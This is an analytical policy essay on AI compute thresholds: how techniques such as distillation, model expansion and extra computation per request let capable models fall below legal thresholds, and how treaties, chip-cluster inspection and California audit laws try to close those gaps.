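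How serious the failure is depends mainly on the size of the savings, which researchers have mostly measured on small models. It also depends on whether the law has another way to reach a capable model below its threshold. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate such a model, but the three US state laws have no other way to reach one.

### Four ways to use less counted compute

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. They took their estimates from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes, and they call for more precise estimates.

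| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not estimated | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing an existing model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the old one is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20–76% | Halve the threshold, or cut it by four-fifths to be cautious |
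| More computation per request | About 100 times, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

### Fine-tuning and the 15 per cent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos plotted three families of fine-tuned models, in which fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the original training compute and could raise test scores a lot, particularly on narrow tasks such as mathematics. But they believe it rarely gives a model new general abilities. Tracking all fine-tuning would also be impractical, because there are so many models. In late 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million, including more than 80,000 versions of Meta's Llama. They therefore want to count fine-tuning only when it is large enough to amount to retraining the model.

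To find that point, they used a scaling law from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study by DeepMind researchers. They assumed that a model's error is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. They put the random variation in error at about 1 per cent, so they looked for a fall of 2 per cent, enough to be 95 per cent confident of a real improvement. If k is the factor by which compute must grow, then

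k^−0.15 = 0.98, so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

A 2 per cent fall therefore takes 14.4 per cent more compute, which they rounded up to 15.

The arithmetic is right, but they seem to have applied the exponent to the wrong quantity. In the Chinchilla paper's fitted formula, error has a floor that no amount of compute removes, and the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the error above it. For the Chinchilla model itself, the formula gives an error of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. Lowering the total by 2 per cent means removing about 16 per cent of the remaining 0.25, which would take roughly three times the compute.

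The scaling law also describes only the main training run, and fine-tuning on well-chosen data can achieve much more with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method called UL2R that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. So 15 per cent is a reasonable round number for exempting developers who make small modifications, but it does not mark the point at which new abilities appear.

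A plain cumulative count, which the EU and the three states use for a developer's own fine-tuning, can cover a model that the 15 per cent rule leaves out. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training (the main training run) and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, which exceeds a cumulative threshold of 10²⁶. Under the 15 per cent rule, the fine-tuning does not count because it is 13 per cent of the pre-training compute, so the model is not covered. The results differ only for models whose pre-training took between 8.7 × 10²⁵ (10²⁶ ÷ 1.15) and 10²⁶ FLOP. Below that range, fine-tuning of less than 15 per cent cannot bring the total to 10²⁶.

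Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate their rule with an example that does not work. They write that, with a 15 per cent limit, models developed with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall within the US threshold of 10²⁶. Adding 15 per cent to such a model's compute gives only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of the threshold. They probably took 15 per cent of the threshold by mistake. The error also affects their estimate of the burden on regulators, because they counted the developers with models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

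### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related reinforcement learning techniques. In *kickstarting*, trained AI agents give demonstrations to a new agent, which may surpass them. *Reincarnation* uses earlier agents to train a new one faster than from scratch.

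The evidence that distillation cuts training compute tenfold is mixed. Some of the examples compare size instead of compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model it imitates. In the one comparison plotted against training compute, distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less, a saving of 2.5 times. The savings cited for two other language models are larger. Orca took about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its teachers, and MiniMA learned from Meta's LLaMA2-7B with 50 times less compute. But these figures do not show that either student was as capable as its teacher. The other large savings come from reinforcement learning agents. A kickstarted agent needed 9.58 times fewer training steps to match one trained from scratch. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, but by a factor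 of 2 to 5 when it had to surpass it. If language models behave similarly, distillation helps a developer catch up with the frontier much more than it helps to move past it.

The savings also exclude the compute used to train the teacher. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it and sell only the student. The US state laws largely prevent this, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training the teacher. The gap is wider in the EU, where duties usually begin when a developer places a model on the market and the teacher's compute does not count towards the student's total. But Fenwick, a US law firm, doubts in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the strategy would work, because the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by its benchmark results.

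Both proposed repairs have drawbacks. Covering every model distilled from a covered model would bring in tiny models that copy one harmless skill. The $5 million minimum in New York's abandoned distillation rule would have avoided this. Dividing the threshold by ten assumes that everyone saves a factor of ten in training compute. If the true saving is a factor of 2.5, the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations is 4 × 10²⁵, not 10²⁵.

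Developers can also distill another company's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the improvement to any model cannot be inferred from the number of exchanges. But distillation can add very little compute to the official count. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on all of them once would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold.

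### Expanding a smaller model

A developer can also start a large model from the weights of a smaller one, add new weights and continue training. The larger model learns faster than one started from scratch because part of it is already trained.

The saving of up to 76 per cent comes from DeiT-B, an image model. For language models, the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite report savings of about 22 to 60 per cent, mostly on BERT-Base and small versions of GPT. These models have at most a few hundred million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and the percentages may not hold at that scale.

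But if a model would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch and expansion saves 40 per cent, the developer needs only 7.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the US threshold of 10²⁶ even if every operation counts. A cumulative count would catch a model whose stages are each below the threshold but whose total is above it, for example if the small model took 6 × 10²⁵ and the expansion another 5 × 10²⁵.

Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU, or to 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ on the most cautious assumption. This treats developers unevenly, because one that saved 40 per cent of its training compute by expanding a model would face a lower threshold than one that saved as much through better training data, even though the two models could be equally capable.

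### More computation per request

Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation each time it answers. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a model writes many answers and a program selects the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ with enough computation at this stage, but offers no measurement. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a similar trade-off from benchmark data. They say that the gains usually level off beyond that point, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1 million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. A computer can often check which of a thousand programs runs correctly, which it cannot do for business plans.

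Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would find this worthwhile, because every request becomes more expensive. Their figures allow an estimate of when the extra computation outweighs the saving in training. The computation a model needs per token grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and one trained with 10²⁶ needs about 10¹². If the smaller model uses 1,000 times its usual computation to match the larger one, it needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per token. The developer saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10¹³ on every token, which cancels the saving after a trillion tokens.

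This gap matters most for rare, deliberate misuse, because someone who wants only a few thousand answers to a dangerous question never reaches a trillion tokens, as a popular chatbot quickly does.

The proposed fix would be hard to write into law. Pistillo and Villalobos set a normal level of computation per request, but their figure of 10¹¹ is roughly what a model of that size needs for one token. Under a literal reading, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would exceed the normal level a thousandfold. In their worked example, they also describe an increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), when it is four. A developer that publishes its model's weights also cannot know how much computation other people will use to run it.

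### Efficiency gains without any intent to avoid the law

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, even when nobody is trying to stay below a threshold. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, quotes an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

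If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ after t years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | About 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

At a factor of three a year, the later model would be well below the US threshold but still just above the EU's. At a factor of six, it would be below both, so it is hard to say how long a threshold will keep matching the level of capability it was meant to capture.

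A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain since 2012 depends on scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore exaggerate how quickly small developers can catch up.

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. This growth can continue while the compute needed to match the models first covered keeps falling. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as efficiency improves if the law is meant to cover a particular dangerous capability, and to raise it if the law is meant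 to cover only the most advanced models of the day.

### DeepSeek's models and GPT-5

DeepSeek-V3 is a well-documented example of a capable model below the thresholds, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on Nvidia's H800 chips. Dividing the training compute by this figure gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, or 35 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, which is plausible for a large training run.

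*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates training compute at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and concludes that DeepSeek's design "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws". Both checks use DeepSeek's published figures, so they show that its account is consistent but not that it is complete. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments.

On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed other open models and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released five months earlier, took about 11 times as much compute to train as V3, partly because V3 uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1 models. If the EU had divided its threshold by ten for distilled models, the threshold would have covered V3.

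DeepSeek's later models are stronger evidence. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the largest V4 model uses 49 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek estimates that this model's reasoning ability is only three to six months behind that of the best closed models. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model that uses 16 billion weights per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, the new model performed about as well before fine-tuning as the larger V4 model, with less than half the compute. DeepSeek acknowledges that it still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

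Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused more on the later stages of training. OpenAI has not published either figure. If the estimate is right, the more capable of the two models used less compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 period, defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and GPT-5 would weaken that defence. The law may still cover GPT-5, since a model can use less compute than GPT-4.5 and be far above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

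### Has any developer stayed below a threshold on purpose?

The larger V4 model may be above the EU threshold, even though its pre-training total is 3 per cent below it, because the EU also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for several subjects and then combined their skills in a single model. If the part of that work that counts took more than 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the final model is above the threshold. The formula is approximate, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent.

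A training-compute total just below a threshold would not prove that the developer meant to stay under it, because budget, chip supply and the cost of serving users also limit a model's size. DeepSeek, for example, presents lower costs as a main aim of its designs. Nvidia, by contrast, cut down its H20 chip to fit just below an existing limit. The model examples show that capable models can fall below a threshold, but they include no evidence that any developer kept one there to avoid legal duties.

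Internal documents or a developer's public explanation could settle the question for one model. For the industry as a whole, researchers could look for unusually many models just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. Outsiders cannot yet do this reliably because so many developers keep their training compute secret.

### The case against compute thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Two models that used the same compute also fall on the same side of a threshold, even when only one has had safety training.

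Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat larger ones. The best score on a public leaderboard by a model with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. That difference is still large, but both models were below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the comparison does not show that a model below the threshold can match one above it. DeepSeek's results are better evidence for her view.

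Hooker's biology examples show that a compute threshold can be both too broad and too narrow. The revoked US executive order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Galactica-120B could also work with biological sequences, but it probably fell outside the category because they were not its main training data.

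She also criticised the lack of rules for counting compute, which the EU's 2025 guidelines have partly addressed. Hooker proposes replacing fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, asks governments to consider similar changes. Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which develops AI models and so has an interest in which developers the rules cover.

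Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but say Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They want a threshold to be only a first filter that selects models for closer examination. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise argue that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Many of the measures Hooker would add to an index are unavailable before training, when a regulator may want a developer to start taking precautions.

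Heim and Koessler also regard better training methods as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is fair to the developer, but the law does not cover a capable model below the threshold, whatever the reason.

Heim and Koessler's filter argument works well against the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because a regulator that examines such a model and finds little risk can lift the extra duties, as the EU AI Act allows. It is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because models below the threshold don't get that examination. Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They do not expect these improvements to make up for several generations of growth in compute. In the EU, the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but officials must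 first learn that a model is unusually capable. California, New York and Illinois have no such power, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays outside their definitions whatever later tests show.

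## Proposals to certify countries, AI developers and computing clusters

A training-compute threshold applies to one model at a time, and the developer is the first to judge whether its model exceeds it. Some proposals would instead certify or inspect things that are harder to hide, such as a country's regulatory system or a building full of chips. California and the White House have focused on the developer's safety controls.

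### Countries that supervise their developers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would check whether a country's oversight of AI meets agreed minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies, partly because countries with leading developers worry about their technology leaking to foreign inspectors. A country without the expertise to monitor its firms could ask the organisation to do it.

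Members would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries. The Kimberley Process puts similar pressure on governments that stay out.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that a country should have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, and each is tempted to leave it to the others. This condition would make punishment the default, so governments would have to act together to prevent it.

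The import ban would be difficult to apply because customs officers could not tell from a shirt whether an uncertified country's AI model had designed it or scheduled the factory's work. They could more easily enforce a ban on products that contain the model itself, but that ban would not cover products made with the model's help. The G7 had a similar problem tracing Russian diamonds cut in India.

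The certificate also would not guarantee the safety of any particular model. If a certified country's regulator overlooked a reckless developer, that developer's products would still move freely.

### What counts as civilian AI

The proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes a project only if the state has direct authority over building the AI and the purpose is sensitive, "such as the military or intelligence services".

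Renaming a commercial model a "national AI project" would not meet either condition. A state-owned company that builds a chatbot for the tax office meets the first condition but not the second, because the purpose is not sensitive. A private company that sells a finished commercial model to an army is a less clear case. The state did not direct the model's development, so the definition seems to count it as civilian. But Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is applied, which suggests that the army's use of the model is military.

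Besides relabelling a project to shelter it, a government could put the laboratory under its defence ministry and give the model a real military purpose, which would be avoidance rather than evasion. The words "such as" also leave the list of sensitive purposes open, and the government that benefits would probably be the first to interpret those words.

The exclusion would do little for an uncertified country, since the trade restrictions apply to the country as a whole. A certified country would gain much more, because it could keep its certificate and go on importing chips while its most advanced project stayed outside the standards. Drafters could narrow this gap by applying the civilian standards to any state-built model that is later sold or offered to the public, but a model used only by the army would remain exempt.

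Trager and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving these projects out. They expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies, which do most frontier development. International civilian regulation already works in aviation and shipping, whereas they expect military arms control to be slow and difficult. They also hope a civilian regime would test methods that governments could later apply to their armed forces.

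These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but stricter civilian standards would give governments more reason to move projects into the exempt category. Like the diamond scheme's exclusion of state violence, the exemption makes it easier for governments to join and leaves their own conduct unexamined.

### A treaty that limits training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would forbid anyone, including governments, to develop artificial superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that considers human extinction a plausible result of AI far more capable than people. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide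 moratorium on dangerous AI development.

The 2025 draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft relies on proxies. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission from the treaty's technical body, the treaty presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence.

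A *training run* is any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The draft sets three limits:

- Developers may not carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- They may not put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the treaty.
- They must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors.

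The first limit is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in the US state laws, and crossing it would be banned outright. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it would have been illegal. Developers could keep using the model, but further training could add only about 3 per cent to its original compute.

The limits don't cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts or more computation per request. The technical body could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the United States and China could each veto an exemption.

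The articles on training leave unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. Twenty runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would each fall below the reporting limit but total 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The phrase "any computational process" may be broad enough to treat them as one run, but an explicit rule that compute is added up across runs, as in the EU guidelines, would remove the doubt.

### Sixteen chips for ninety days

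Governments would monitor the chips to detect forbidden runs. The draft defines a *covered chip cluster* as a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Covered clusters would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to perform workloads together.

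The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes matters for chips like the H20, which has a low computing speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. If the definition counted only speed, someone could own 106 H20s without having a covered cluster. The memory limit reduces that to 13.

A set of exactly 16 H100s is not covered. Scher and colleagues assume that such a set would run at half its rated 8-bit speed, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds, so in that time it could perform

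1.58 × 10¹⁶ × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Limit | FLOP | Days for one set of 16 H100s | Sets needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and approval | 10²² | 7.3 | 1 |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 73 | 1 |
| Ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | About 730 | 9 |

A single unmonitored set could therefore exceed the limit on modifying an older model in under eleven weeks. The run would break the treaty, but inspectors would not detect it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but think governments can prevent large modifications. This arithmetic makes it doubtful that governments could stop anyone with half a million dollars to spend on chips.

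Nine sets of chips could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days if they lost no time exchanging results. If the treaty applied to each set separately, as the MTOPS limits applied to each computer separately, it would cover none of the nine. The draft therefore counts chips together when they share a task, however slow the links between them. It also forbids governments to split up clusters to escape the definition, which would make such splitting a breach of the treaty instead of lawful avoidance. Rotating small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring is forbidden too.

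Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a cluster of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. To find small clusters, governments would depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years to keep the same control over capabilities. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China,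 approved it.

### Chips for members only

Both the draft treaty and the International AI Organization would use access to chips as a reward for joining. Under the treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The treaty would base eligibility on whether the buyer's country accepts inspection, whereas current US rules base it mainly on the buyer's location and ownership.

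Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the executive council's consent even between members, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. Sales to non-members would also need authorisation for non-AI chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

A company in a non-member country could still rent chips inside a member country. US officials tried to close this gap in November 2026. The gap would matter less under the treaty, which regulates what chips do as well as where they go. Inspectors would monitor the rented chips and could stop a forbidden training run regardless of who ordered it. Scher and colleagues mention banning remote access by non-members as a possible further step.

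### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors at a data centre could establish fairly reliably whether the hardware is covered by counting chips, comparing serial numbers with the declared register and checking how the machines are connected. Finding out what the chips are calculating is harder. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues, because with current methods training needs much faster links between chips than inference does. Inspectors could also require slow cables, which would let the chips answer users' requests but make training a large model impractical.

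The data centre's operator would declare the work in an approved training run, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched. This would help verify both the number of operations and the method, but inspectors would learn nothing about chips the operator had not declared.

Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually do some of this remotely, or disable chips if a government refused inspection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by capable governments, and they are not aware of much progress since it was made. Until such versions are ready, they would rely on inspectors with physical access. If the available checks could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

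None of these measurements would show whether a project was civilian in Trager and colleagues' sense. A chip does the same calculations for a defence ministry as for a company, so an inspector would need contracts and other records to tell which one a project was for. The draft treaty avoids this problem by covering both civilian and non-civilian projects, though it allows less physical access and more automated checks at sites that are sensitive for national security.

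### California's rules for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on independent checks of AI. Both regulate the people who do the checking, and one of them, SB 813, expressly allows developers to operate without an audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria and procedures for designating *independent verification organizations*. An applicant must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, and it proposes its own tests and methods. An organization may accept a fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

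The law defines a *covered AI audit* as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". An auditor might check, for example, whether a large developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53. Testing a model for dangerous abilities seems to count only if it is part of checking such a control.

The text is also slightly inconsistent about what a verifier does. It defines a verifier as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But under a later clause, a verifier can register without checking compliance with state law. A designated verifier could apparently do only risk assessments, which the definition of a covered audit does not clearly include.

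Under an earlier version of the law, a state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A certificate under the advanced standards would have given buyers information about the system itself. The final law does not have these two levels, and the state must publish a statement that it is not endorsing any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

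The companion law regulates who may sell audits. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits. They must not have financial or other ties that would impair their independence, and may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements. These rules address false or biased certificates, but even an honest auditor can examine only what the developer hires it to examine.

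### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

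The accord refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" (much of its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Only the six signatories have made commitments under it, which leaves out Microsoft and China's DeepSeek, for example. Read literally, "training and deploying" also excludes a company that trains a frontier model but has not deployed it, whereas SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training.

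The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an honest auditor could approve weak controls that worked as designed. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, this would be means-ends decoupling. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", a term in the accord's title that had no federal definition when the companies signed.

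### Certificates for part of a company

Companies can already get certificates that cover only some of their work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company chooses the scope of the management system to be certified, and the certificate states that scope, which might be only one product or office.

SB 813 allows the same thing. It defines a covered audit as one of "an AI system or model", so an audit can be complete even if it covers only one of a developer's models. Suppose a company sells three chatbots and uses a fourth, much more capable model only for its own research. It hires a designated verifier to audit the least capable chatbot, and the verifier honestly finds that chatbot's controls adequate. The company can then advertise that a state-designated organisation has audited its AI. Customers may assume that the audit covered the research model too,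 much as diamond buyers may read more into "conflict-free" than the certificate covers. Even perfect enforcement would not prevent this, because the audit contains no false statement.

The accord's wording is better on this point. Each company promises controls for "its models", without excluding any, and the auditor is supposed to assess those controls, so an audit of one chatbot would not seem to satisfy the commitment. But there is no common audit method and no regulator to enforce the promise, so each company and its auditor can decide between themselves what the audit covers.

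California could require every audit report to list the models and versions examined, the controls tested and any frontier models left out. That would cost little and would let a careful customer notice the missing research model. But the company could still choose its safest model for the audit unless the state also set a minimum scope, such as every frontier model the company has trained, including those it uses only internally. The state would also need to define when a model has changed enough to require another audit, since a developer can fine-tune it soon after the first.

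## Fixed thresholds, open-ended standards and the cost of broad scope

Drafters could try to stop a company from having only its safest chatbot audited in two ways. They could specify in advance which models an audit must include, for example every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Or they could require an audit of "all models that pose a serious risk" and let an official or judge decide later whether the company left one out. With a numerical threshold, companies know which models are covered, but they can avoid an audit by staying just below it. Open-ended wording is harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for honest companies to know which models they must include.

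### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes legal rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a *rule* before anyone acts, but leave the content of a *standard* to whoever judges the act afterwards. For example, a law that covers "lots above 10 kilograms" sets a rule, while one that covers "harmful quantities of kelmite" sets a standard.

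Rules usually cost more to write than standards because lawmakers have to work out the answers themselves. Standards cost more to follow and apply because each trader and judge has to work out the answers again. Suppose a detailed rule would cost a government $5 million to write and a standard $500,000, and that deciding whether a shipment is covered costs $2,000 under the rule and $20,000 under the standard. The rule saves $18,000 per shipment, so it recovers its extra $4.5 million drafting cost after 250 shipments. On cost alone, rules suit thousands of similar chip exports, while standards may suit a few dozen frontier models that differ in important ways.

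Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out how it applies to them. With a standard, they have to guess what a judge will later decide. Whether a law is a rule or a standard doesn't determine how detailed it is, since a rule can be as simple as a weight limit or as complicated as the US entry for AI chips.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and move towards detailed rules as knowledge improves. They want regulators to watch closely how developers apply the principles and to build expertise urgently. But they also assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and little access to information, which makes close supervision difficult.

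Their proposal mostly concerns what developers must do once a law covers them. A government can use a numerical threshold to decide which developers are covered and principles to set their obligations. California's SB 53 comes close to this, since it has a compute threshold but lets large developers write their own safety frameworks.

### When staying below a threshold pays

A company that wants to avoid a threshold lawfully has to give something up, such as a heavier shipment, a faster chip or a larger model. If V is the value of the activity and B is the burden of being covered, the company gains by staying below the threshold when

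V(as planned) − V(at the threshold) < B.

Suppose AI developers train the largest models their chips allow, and each doubling of training compute is worth $100 million after costs. Suppose also that a law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer planning a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would lose $100 million × log₂(1.2), or about $26 million, by stopping at the threshold.

| Planned training compute | Value lost by stopping at 10²⁶ | If coverage costs $10 million | If coverage costs $30 million |
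|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10²⁶ | $7 million | Stops | Stops |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $26 million | Continues | Stops |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $58 million | Continues | Continues |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | Continues | Continues |

At a compliance burden of $30 million, every developer planning to use up to about 1.23 × 10²⁶ FLOP stops at the threshold. If developers can recover half the lost value in other ways, such as by using more computation per request, those planning to use up to about 1.52 × 10²⁶ FLOP stop there too. A threshold is therefore most vulnerable when compliance is expensive and the feature it measures is easy to replace. Rosewood traders could avoid controls at almost no cost by carving a plank into a chair leg, whereas Nvidia had to give up most of the H20's computing speed to stay within export limits.

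The sudden jump in the burden causes much of the problem. If the burden rose by $3 million for every 10 per cent above the threshold, no developer in this example would stop at the threshold, because the next 10 per cent of compute is worth about $14 million. However, many duties, such as publishing a safety framework, are hard to introduce gradually.

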